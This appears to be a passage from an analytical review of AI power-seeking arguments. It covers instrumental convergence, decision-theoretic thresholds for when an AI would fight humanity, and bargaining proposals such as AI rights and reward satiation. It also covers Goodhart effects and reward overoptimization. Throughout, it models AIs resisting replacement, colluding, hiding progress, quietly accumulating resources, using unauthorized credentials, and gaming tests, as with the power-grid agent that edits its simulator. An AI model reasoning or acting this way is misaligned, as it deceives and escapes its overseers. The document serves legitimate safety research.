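Gallow uses random goals too, but reaches a less worrying conclusion. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are randomly sampled from all possible desires about how the world might go. In any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. For example, it is as likely to prefer calculating more digits of pi as it is to prefer pausing to use humanity's atoms.

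With three or more options, Sia is no longer equally likely to choose each one. Sia's utility for a certain outcome varies more from one set of desires to another than its utility for a mixture of outcomes, because high and low values in a mixture partly cancel. Under Gallow's assumptions, this spread is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. The square root is 1 for a sure thing, 0.71 for an even chance of two outcomes and 0.5 for four equally likely ones. The act with the widest spread is the most likely to be the best option, and also the most likely to be the worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the chances of being chosen are about 38, 33 and 29 percent, from the widest spread to the narrowest.

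Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. In sequences of choices, he also finds biases towards keeping the same desires and towards acts that allow more choices later. He finds none towards survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or resources. Staying alive might even leave more to chance, since a powerful new agent can make the future harder to predict.

Tarsney's argument for survival and Gallow's doubts about it differ in one assumption. Tarsney supposes that an agent that stays alive and does nothing can get the same lottery as one that dies. Gallow treats these as different worlds and lets his hypothetical agent, Sia, care about the difference, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's. Tarsney's assumption fits an agent that cares only about a product, such as digits or paperclips, and not about how it is made. Gallow's fits an agent with preferences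 about its own conduct, including a dislike of taking power. But nobody would build most of the desires in Gallow's sample into a machine, so an even chance in his model is not a forecast either.

Some goals that people would build into an AI give it no use for power. If an agent wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop technology or hoard resources would delay the milk. Bostrom's reasoning works best for goals that extend far into the future and can always be achieved to a greater degree.

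Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that gives up a goal does not thereby fail to do what its goals require, because it no longer has that goal. A likely reply is that the agent, like the imagined Go program, judges the change by the goal it has when deciding. This fits Gallow's finding of a bias towards desire preservation, but he also gives a counterexample. Sia's only goal is to press the left button as often as possible. Pressing it makes Sia want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one switches the goal back. In this case, Sia best achieves its original goal by letting that goal change.

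### Dreamland

Thorstad uses a thought experiment to question whether counting states is a good way to predict behaviour. He takes the two-room example and replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other but can never leave. In every state it does something harmless, like counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the rooms offer. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going there. If the rooms offer 4 places to settle and Dreamland offers 996, the best place is in Dreamland in 99.6 percent of the possible arrangements of rewards among these places.

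If this prediction is good, developers can easily make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If it is bad, that is presumably because a sensible agent would see that all the dreams are much the same and value them about as much as a single shutdown state. In that case, the number of states is weak evidence of what agents prefer, and it is a poor reason to expect them to avoid shutdown just because shutdown is only one state.

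Someone who believes in convergence can answer that the real world contains matter and energy, which many goals can use, while Dreamland contains only sheep. I think this is right, and it is a better argument than the count, since it is based on what particular goals need.

### Open aeroplane windows

Garfinkel makes a related objection in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, an interview by Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020). He argues that the share of possible goals that make an agent dangerous is weak evidence about the goals developers will actually produce. Similarly, most possible ways of making an aeroplane would leave some of its windows open in flight. If a plane has 100 windows that can each be open or shut, only one of about 10³⁰ combinations has them all shut. This is no reason to think passengers are in danger, because engineers do not choose a combination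 at random.

Thorstad (2024) calls this problem "designer neutrality" in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. In his later paper he gives a more personal example. He slightly values helping an old lady across the street and strongly objects to robbing her, so the two outcomes might score 1 and −100. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of ways to shuffle the scores that favour a crime. It does not make him any more likely to commit one, because the values he got from his upbringing were not assigned at random.

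Turner and colleagues anticipate this objection. They accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and reply that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad power-seeking. That may be true, but it is a separate premise about how difficult the engineering is, and the theorems do not show it.

Tarsney replies more carefully that if agents tend to seek power by default, and if it is hard to check that training has removed the tendency, developers should not be extremely confident that a new system lacks it. On this view, the count describes only what happens without successful design. Nobody can yet inspect an AI system's goals the way an engineer can walk down a plane's aisle and look at the windows. As with the cleaning robot, more than one goal may fit the same training, so developers' good intentions do not determine which one a system ends up with. This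 makes an accident more plausible than in the case of the plane. But training may favour some of the remaining goals over others, so counting them does not give a probability.

The aeroplane comparison also fails because shut windows help a plane do its job, while power would make many of the jobs people want from AI easier. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose version of the argument Thorstad examines, thinks it is difficult to find useful goals for which power would not be valuable. A system with the goal of curing cancer could use money, laboratories and computing power, and it would need to stay switched on. Careful designers would choose this goal, so careful design does not refute the claim that most goals make power useful.

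It could well make the catastrophic pursuit claim false. Thorstad points out that a system that slightly overvalues green tea is misaligned but no threat. To be a threat, a system would have to care far too little about disempowering people, or value something else so much that a feasible amount of it would outweigh their disempowerment. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It said it would not give everyone tumours to speed up research. The answer shows that the model can recognise the objection, but it is weak evidence of what a much more capable system would do.

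Seeking power does not always mean taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings. Each has complete power over the pizza without taking any from the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way, so the danger from a power-seeking AI depends partly on how far its goals differ from ours.

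### Which claim holds at any speed

The truth of the usefulness claim does not depend on takeoff speed. Money, energy and continued existence help with most long-term goals whether AI improves over a weekend or over fifty years. This is also the best established of the three claims, provided that it excludes errands like fetching milk and covers only whether such resources would help if the agent could get them easily. The case for it does not rely on random goals, because anyone can check it against goals that people would really give an AI, such as running a business or designing drugs.

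The pursuit claim depends on what an agent must give up for power and its chances of success, as well as on its goals. In Tarsney's simplest cases, where an agent gives up nothing to gain power, the claim holds at any takeoff speed for agents that maximize expected utility and have no preferences about their own conduct. When gaining power requires a sacrifice, the risk an agent will accept depends on how much it would gain and how bad failure would be, and both can change with takeoff speed. Bostrom's strongest statements are about an agent in an unusual position. He says an agent would place a very high value on improving its own mind if its goals were fairly unbounded and it could become the first superintelligence. The agent he expects to colonize the universe has no serious rivals. He grants that agents competing with others of similar power may not find it worthwhile to acquire more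 resources, and that such competition may be an important qualification to his examples. A sudden takeoff is more likely to leave one agent without serious rivals, so whether the broad version of the pursuit claim is true probably depends on takeoff speed.

None of these arguments establishes the catastrophic pursuit claim at any takeoff speed, though that does not make it false. Tarsney notes that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Thorstad asks whether a wide range of agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, but a risk argument doesn't need to show that much, since one such agent might be enough if it could succeed. If each of 100 systems independently had a 1 percent chance of having a goal that led it to do this, the chance that at least one had such a goal would be about 63 percent.

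The weight of the usefulness claim therefore probably depends on the AI's chances of success. The fact that power would help an AI adds little to the probability of catastrophe if the AI would probably fail to gain power and lose what it already has, but much more if it can expect to win.

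## Convergent goals in agents that cannot take over

An AI's chance of winning depends partly on its rivals. Other systems may be about as capable, and companies, courts and armies can switch an AI off or take away what it has gained.

Carl Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that the drives Omohundro described are less threatening in an AI that might defeat humanity but could not be sure of doing so. Lower odds of victory make the AI less likely to win a conflict and give it less reason to start one. Whether it starts one depends on how it values cooperation compared with victory and defeat.

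### When conflict pays

Let W be the value an agent puts on winning a conflict with humanity, F the value of failing, C the value of cooperating instead, and p its chance of winning. On average the conflict is worth pW + (1 − p)F, so the agent does better by fighting if

pW + (1 − p)F > C

Subtracting F from both sides gives p(W − F) > C − F, and therefore

p > (C − F) / (W − F)

Tarsney's limit on the risk an agent will accept for power is the same inequality, written as a chance of failure. Only the position of C between F and W matters, so we can set W to 1 and F to 0, which makes the threshold C.

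An agent might want as much matter and energy as possible and value each extra unit as much as the last. If working with people gets it a thousandth of what victory would, C is 0.001 and it will fight whenever its chance of winning is above 0.1 percent. At 1 percent, it would fight even though it expects to lose. A second agent might want little more than to keep running and solve chess problems, which people are happy to let it do. If its C is 0.95, it will fight only when its chance of winning is above 95 percent. Power would be useful to both agents, but when the chance of winning is between 0.1 and 95 percent, only the first would fight for it.

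Suppose nobody knows an AI's goals, and C is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The AI then starts a conflict with probability p and wins it with probability p, so the chance of a takeover is p². The table compares this with an AI that is almost impossible to satisfy.

| Chance of winning | Takeover, if C could be anything | Failed attempt, if C could be anything | Takeover, if C is near 0 |
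|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 9% | 90% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 9% | 10% |

Cutting an AI's odds of success from 90 to 10 percent makes a takeover 81 times less likely if C could be anything, but only nine times less likely if the AI is insatiable. Shulman's second effect therefore depends on at least some AI systems being content with what cooperation offers and judging their odds correctly, since an overconfident AI will start conflicts it should expect to lose.

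People disagree about how large C would be. Carlsmith (2024) points out in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* that the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and in many different ways. Without that assumption, an AI faces much more complicated trade-offs. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) takes the case for a takeover seriously but grants that disempowering humanity has expected downsides for most final goals, which might outweigh the benefits. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, worries less about takeover than many others, because seizing power violently has downsides that gaining it lawfully does not. Another reader of the essay thinks an AI unsure of winning would still put almost no value on peaceful alternatives, because its values would barely overlap with ours and promises to share resources with it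 would fail.

### An agent that expects people to replace it

C also depends on what the agent expects people to do. Suppose the chess-loving agent thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its developers will replace it, and regards being replaced as no better than defeat. Its C falls from 0.95 to 0.095, so a one-in-ten chance of winning is now enough. If it is certain that they will replace it, C falls to zero and any chance of winning is enough.

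*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models an agent that people might shut down at any step. For simplicity, it assumes that the agent always wins if it confronts them, though at a cost. A similar example shows what happens when winning is uncertain. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step and values each later step 1 percent less than the one before. Permanent control is then worth 100 points. Cooperation is worth about 50 points if people have a 1 percent chance of shutting the agent down at each step, and about 9 if the chance is 10 percent. If defeat is worth nothing, the agent does better by confronting people only when its chance of winning is above about 50 percent in the first case and 9 percent in the second.

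An agent may have no reason to resist being replaced. If its only goal is to finish today's task, it loses nothing when people switch it off tomorrow.

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law as it stands keeps C low for the agents that do mind. The law treats an AI system as its owner's property. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, point out that a company would rather have a system that shares 80 percent of its goals than one that shares 40 percent, so it has good reason to replace the second. That system can foresee this and has reason to resist. They describe the result as a game in which each side can attack the other or leave it alone:

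| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

People and the AI each score more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Threatening punishment does not deter an AI that already expects people to switch it off, because the punishment would be no worse than what it expects anyway.

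The payoffs are invented, and Salib and Goldstein say that different ones could produce a different game. They apply the game only to AI systems of roughly human ability, because people can switch off a much weaker system and a much stronger one may not need to bargain.

### Absolute power and a world of many powers

Tarsney reaches a similar view without assuming anything about how content an AI would be. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so an agent that maximizes expected utility can never do better. Almost absolute power is almost as attractive, since a slightly smaller set of options lowers expected utility only slightly. If an AI has a good chance of such power, we can predict much of what it will do from instrumental convergence, unless seeking power has serious downsides for it or its other prospects are already excellent.

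Tarsney contrasts this with a world like ours, where even the most powerful people cannot hope for anything like absolute power. Seeking power in such a world is usually risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life. We may then be able to predict little about what an AI will do from the fact that power serves most goals.

Tarsney does not work out how often an agent with random goals would seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure is bad for it. Suppose, for example, that there are three possible outcomes, worth 0, m and 1 to the agent, where m is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Cooperation gives each outcome an equal chance. An agent that fights chooses the outcome if it wins and gets the worst one if it loses. Cooperation is then worth (1 + m)/3, which lies between one third and two thirds, and fighting is worth the agent's chance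 of winning. No such agent fights if that chance is below one third, half fight if it is one half, and all fight if it is above two thirds.

These limits depend on the agent's goals. If there are a thousand equally likely outcomes and the agent cares about only one, cooperation is worth 0.001 to it, the same as it was to the agent that wanted unlimited resources.

### Smaller versions of the same goals

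An AI with no chance of taking over the world might still want to keep running, earn money or get into a computer system it is barred from. The same threshold applies, but the AI has less to gain and less to lose.

Suppose an AI agent needs a file it has no permission to open to finish a report. It values finishing tonight at 1, and asking for permission and waiting at 0.6. It could also use a colleague's password. If people would only take the password away after catching it, an outcome it values at 0.5, then using the password has the higher expected value when its chance of getting away with it is above (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 20 percent. If they would take it off the project, which it values at 0, the threshold rises to 60 percent.

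Convergence may therefore predict small violations better than takeover attempts, since a small violation often carries very little risk for the agent. People can also learn from small violations. If each one has an independent 2 percent chance of being discovered, there is only about a 13 percent chance that a hundred of them all go unnoticed.

Small gains can still add up. An agent that would attempt a takeover at a 30 percent chance of success may be harmless while its chance is 1 percent. But it could spend years quietly collecting money, computing power and access to important systems, without any single step looking like a takeover attempt.

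### Many AI systems acting together

Ten AI systems might be able to take over together even if each would fail alone. Whether they would try depends partly on how they would divide what they gained. If ten resource-hungry systems with different goals expect equal shares, victory is worth 0.1 to each instead of 1. The chance of success each needs for the attempt to be worthwhile then rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent, which is still very low.

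If the ten agents are copies that all want the universe to contain more paperclips, they have nothing to divide among themselves, and the threshold stays at 0.1 percent. Salib and Goldstein treat copies as a single decision-maker if they have identical goals and can coordinate. Identical training does not guarantee a shared goal. If each copy wants a high score for its own work, the copies may still compete.

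A plot also has to stay secret. If each of ten systems independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them do is about 35 percent. Copies of one model are more likely to all make the same choice, so people would learn more by questioning ten different models than ten copies. This makes variety among AI systems useful even if none of them is fully trustworthy.

### Making cooperation worth more

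People can try to prevent a conflict by raising C as well as by lowering p. Shulman suggests that if developers cannot make AI reliably safe, they could still build systems whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and make credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI gains from cooperation and what it gains from victory.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* turns the first idea into a procedure. Some AI systems may mainly want a grader to give them high scores, which costs developers almost nothing. Developers could promise a system the top score on every task unless they catch it undermining their control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work. To find out how much is enough, they would look for an offer that the system values about as much as a 99 percent chance of the cheap thing it wants most. A system with only such wants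 should then attempt a takeover only if

p > 0.99 × (its confidence that the developers will keep their promise)

If an agent thinks there is an even chance that developers will keep their promises to it, about a 50 percent chance of success is enough to make acting against the developers worthwhile. Developers therefore have a strong reason to keep such promises, even in experiments.

Redwood Research sees several ways for this to fail. An AI might overestimate its odds of taking over, and a vastly superhuman one might be right to think it would succeed. An AI might have a more ambitious goal beneath its easily satisfied ones. If nine tenths of its motivation is a desire for high scores and one tenth is a desire for power, satisfying the first could leave the second to drive its behavior, although the AI would still not want to lose its scores by getting caught. It may also be hard to find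 out what an AI wants. When Redwood Research explained the idea to Claude Opus 4.6 and offered it a choice of rewards, the model generally denied having preferences of its own.

Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract between humans and AI systems not to attack each other would be worthless, since after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as some computing power in exchange for a vaccine. In their model, each trade gives both sides 3 points, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 points it could get by a surprise attack.

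They leave out discounting and say it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. But if each trade is worth even 0.1 percent less than the one before, all future trades together are worth only 3,000, so no number of them is enough. This matters less if trades are very frequent, because the discount between trades would then be tiny.

Trade also requires trust, since each side should attack if it expects the other to. Let q be the AI's confidence that people will keep trading and not attack, and let V be the total value of trade. Trading is then worth qV and attacking is worth 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q), so trading is better if

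q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000)

After 1,667 trades, V is 5,001, and the AI would have to be 99.9 percent confident. After twice as many trades, about 17 percent would be enough. Salib and Goldstein think that a legal commitment to AI rights would help create this trust, and they cite research that links trade between countries and communities with less violence. That evidence is encouraging, but it comes from people, who cannot copy themselves quickly as an AI might.

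AI systems also need a reason to go on trading once they do every job better than people. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays an accountant $300, because doing them herself would cost her $500 in lost work. An AI that is short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for more valuable work. But Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI short of energy, which people need to stay alive, would have a strong incentive to take it and let people starve.

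Cooperation could also erode without any AI deciding to end it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models selection among AI lineages that people repair and restore. In this model, selection favours aligned behaviour only if people can tell fairly accurately which systems are helping them and the systems cannot easily restore themselves. In one example, selection stops favouring aligned behaviour once a lineage is about a fifth as good at restoring itself as people are, however accurately people judge the systems.

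The main objection to giving AI systems rights is that rights would also raise p, their chance of winning. Suppose an AI has a C of 0.3 and a 20 percent chance of winning, so it keeps the peace. If contracts raise its C to 0.5 but the money it earns raises its chance of winning to 60 percent, it now has reason to attack. Salib and Goldstein reply that trade would remain the better choice until AI became extremely powerful, and that the law could make AI rights conditional on not building up the means to harm people. They would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep their affairs fully private.

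*How to Count AIs* (2026) discusses a similar proposal, a kind of corporation for AI agents called an A-corp, and the worry that it would give a deceptive AI the resources for a treacherous turn. It replies that such an AI would otherwise gather resources less visibly, while the law could confiscate an A-corp's assets. It adds that many A-corps would profit from trade and so have their own reason to stop rogue systems. This last point is weaker if most A-corps run on copies of the same model.

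### Bargains while power is shifting

If a war between people and AI would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side were equally likely to win, each could expect to get 40 percent on average by fighting. Salib and Goldstein use this example to show that both sides would do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40 percent. Such a split always exists if war is destructive, but people and AI may still fail to agree on one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes how rational agents can fight because each has committed in advance to demands the other will not accept. It also suggests that AI systems may be unusually good at making credible promises, for example by letting others inspect copies of them.

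Bargains are harder to reach when one side is quickly getting stronger. Suppose a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and the winner would take the rest. If an AI has a 10 percent chance of winning this year, people can expect 72 percent of all resources by fighting now (90 percent of the remaining 80). If the AI's chance will be 90 percent next year, it could then insist on at least 72 percent, leaving people with 28 at most. Ignoring what each side gets in the meantime, people do better to attack now unless the AI can bind itself to ask for less. The AI therefore has reason to hide its progress or strike first. If its chance rises only to 15 percent, it can expect 12 percent from a war, so a deal could leave people with as much as 88 percent, and neither side needs to hurry. In this example, if the AI can't bind itself, a deal becomes impossible once its chance next year is above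 35 percent.

Fast progress therefore makes peaceful bargains less stable, even if it is continuous and no AI has a decisive strategic advantage yet. Slow progress gives both sides more time to build trust, and it probably keeps any one system's odds of victory low for longer. But if companies retire each model after a few months, slow progress also means many generations of AI systems that expect to be replaced and so have less to lose.

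An AI without a decisive advantage can still have an incentive to fight for power, as the agent with a threshold of 0.1 percent shows. Whether the incentive is strong enough to act on depends on its odds, its goals and what it can get peacefully. The claim that most goals make power useful therefore adds most to the probability of catastrophe when AI systems are hard to satisfy, expect people to replace them, or can act together.

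## Goodhart effects: what happens when a proxy is optimized

How much an AI would gain from fighting people depends partly on how much its goals differ from theirs. Premise 5 of the classic argument, that goals are hard to specify, gives one reason to expect a difference, because a proxy can closely track what people want until something optimizes it.

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The better-known version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither version explains why this happens, and there is more than one reason.

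### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four mechanisms:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high score also selects for a lucky error. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get tall players, but not the best ones.
- Extremal: optimization leads to cases unlike those in which the proxy was reliable. Someone who has learned how wind speed changes with height near the ground will make bad predictions higher up, where the relationship is different.
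- Causal: somebody changes the proxy without changing the goal. A teacher who alters the marks on a test raises the scores, but the pupils have learned nothing more.
- Adversarial: another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. The authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional kind is not really what Goodhart's original law was about, and that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful. The first objection matters for AI risk because regressional error alone is often fairly harmless. The result is worse than the score suggests, but a higher score can still mean a better result, whereas with the other three kinds it can mean a worse one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) finds the extremal kind especially worrying because a system's behaviour can change sharply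 outside the familiar range with little or no warning. The treacherous turn is an adversarial case, in which a system exploits people's use of good behaviour as a proxy for good goals.

### The best of a thousand candidates

Suppose someone has to choose one of 1,000 candidates, such as draft answers from a chatbot. The true value V of each candidate is a random number from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Nobody can see V, so the chooser uses a proxy score

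U = V + X

where the error X is independent of V and has the same distribution. The highest of the 1,000 scores is about 4.6 on average. A candidate with score U has an expected true value of

E[V | U] = U × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. The two variances are equal here, so the winner's true value is about 2.3 and the other 2.3 is luck. Someone who could see V directly would get about 3.2, and someone who chose at random would get 0. The proxy greatly overestimates the winner, but it is still a good way to choose.

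This depends on large errors being very rare. Suppose instead that the chance of an error above x is 1/x², for any x above 1. One candidate in 100 then has an error above 10, and the largest error among 1,000 candidates is typically around 40. No true value is close to that, so the winner is almost always the candidate with the largest error, and its true value is about what a random choice would give.

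| Number of candidates | Winner's true value, normal errors | Winner's true value, errors with a 1/x² tail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 0.003 |

Errors of the second sort are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results for a chooser who accepts any candidate above a threshold, assuming that the errors are independent of true value. If the errors have much heavier tails than true value, the expected true value falls back to the average as the threshold rises. If their tails are light enough and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

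"Catastrophic" is a strong word for the first result, since optimization leaves people neither better nor worse off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the weak form of the law. In the strong form, further optimization does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between the goal and the measure.

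Whether a proxy's error is independent of true value matters as much as how heavy the error's tails are. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, a proxy scores very good and very bad candidates exactly, but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on mediocre ones, whose true value lies between −1 and 1. The errors average zero and have light tails. But a candidate with a true value of 5 is far rarer than a mediocre one with a lucky error of 4 or 5, so the top scores go to mediocre candidates. The winner's true value ends up no higher than 1, however hard the chooser searches.

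Developers train chatbots on a learned proxy of this kind. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score highly on the reward model. They often add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, measured by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A chatbot could raise its average score enormously by giving a wildly overrated answer on rare occasions, with hardly any change in its KL divergence.

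In tests of two reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for inputs that the larger model scored too highly found nothing extreme. These results are reassuring about those two models, but no search can cover all of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

### When the proxy leaves something out

The errors in the last example were random. A proxy can also fail because it omits something people care about. Suppose welfare depends on two things, a and b, which share 100 units of resources:

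welfare = ln a + ln b, where a + b ≤ 100

Because of the logarithms, each extra unit adds less than the one before. An AI's job is to increase a, and nobody measures b. Both start at 20, so 60 units are unused.

| a | b | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 6.0 |
| 80 | 20 | 7.4 |
| 95.8 | 4.2 | 6.0 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

The AI first uses up the spare resources, which makes people better off. After that, it can raise a only by taking from b. By the third row, people have lost everything they gained. Between the last two rows, a rises by less than 1 percent and welfare falls by half. Welfare has no lower limit as b approaches zero. An even split would have given a welfare of 7.8.

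Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that, under certain conditions, optimizing any fixed proxy that omits something people care about eventually makes them arbitrarily worse off. Roughly, the conditions are that people care about every attribute, the attributes compete for limited resources, and an extra unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less value the more of that attribute there already is. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very far. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation website care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy covers only the first two. As the proxy is optimized, total value rises at first and then collapses, and the same happens with every other pair of attributes the designers could have picked.

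These conditions do much of the work. If b could never fall below 10, the worst outcome in the example would be a welfare of 6.8, which is better than the start. The theorem also has the AI optimizing forever while nobody steps in. (Whether a small omission would really be so costly for human beings is a question about how fragile their values are.)

A proxy can wrongly include things as well as omit them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a small reward to something useful only as a means. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for spending its money to finish a project, which it can do once every 1,000 steps, and the proxy mistakenly adds 1 point for every step it holds money. Finishing projects averages 0.1 points per step and holding money earns 1, so the best policy under this proxy is to hoard the money and never spend it, even though the mistaken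 reward is only a hundredth of the reward for finishing a project.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a fixed goal would need to contain for a very capable AI to pursue it safely. They imagine a coding agent that runs a power grid's software. Its goal is based on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits. It then changes the simulator so the code still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

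In the simplest version of their model, a share q of outcomes is safe, each outcome has a probability p of being within the AI's reach, and the designer wants a probability T of a safe result. The goal must then contain at least

(1/p) × [T log₂(T/q) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about what people want. The factor 1/p is there because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will turn out to be possible, so the goal has to cover many alternatives. If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a million is possible, and T is 90 percent, the answer is about 8.5 million bits. That is only a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues think realistic cases are far worse, because describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes and the goal might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

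Their main theorem assumes that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about similar outcomes. They relax this by letting the AI generalize perfectly within fixed groups of outcomes but not between them, and argue that the total would still be enormous. The argument is weakest here for language models, which can apply what they have learned about human values to new cases. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) cautions more generally that earlier papers on Goodhart's law were not concerned with which models would be informative about extinction. A proof that welfare falls without limit in a model with two resources is weak evidence about how bad things would get in the real world.

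### Measuring overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a learned proxy can be optimized before the true reward suffers. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with this model, set a tenth aside for testing, and trained smaller reward models on the rest. They then optimized against these smaller models using either best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers from a language model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, or reinforcement learning, which trains the language model itself to produce higher-scoring answers.

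Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far optimization has gone. The gold reward followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall, while the proxy score keeps climbing. With best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/2β, and the gain is gone at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Beyond these points, the model is worse than it was before any optimization. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

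Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal mechanism. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which is true of ordinary answers, and then score absurdly long ones highly. Independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because with such errors a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true value. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the proxy more than one with 1.2 billion, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

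Later researchers found the same pattern in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

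Gao and colleagues had no neat formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that developers allow, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

Once the amount of optimization, K, exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, further optimization brings no more benefit and may do harm. Doubling the amount of safe optimization therefore means squaring the amount of data, for example from a thousand comparisons to a million. To test the predicted effect of data, proxies were trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a model with 70 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99 percent of the variation in peak reward, compared with 57 percent for a straight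 line. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), 500 times as much data would raise it by only about 40 percent.

Optimizing a proxy can also start to harm the real objective very early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, its proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while its accuracy on 84 questions kept out of training fell from 50 to 33 percent. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers were 86 words longer on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies.

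### Goals that generalize wrongly

A system can also learn a wrong goal from a good proxy. Suppose developers reward a delivery robot for reaching the right customer, and every customer in training has a red door. The robot may learn to go to red doors. If it later passes the right customer, who has a blue door, to reach a neighbour with a red one, it earns no reward. The developers would agree with that score, so the error is in the goal the robot learned rather than in the proxy.

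The two failures are easy to confuse because both end in a system doing something nobody wanted. The score the proxy would give the bad behaviour usually distinguishes them. The power-grid agent would get a high score for loosening the safety limits, so its designers need a better proxy. The robot would get a low score, so it needs more varied training rather than a better proxy.

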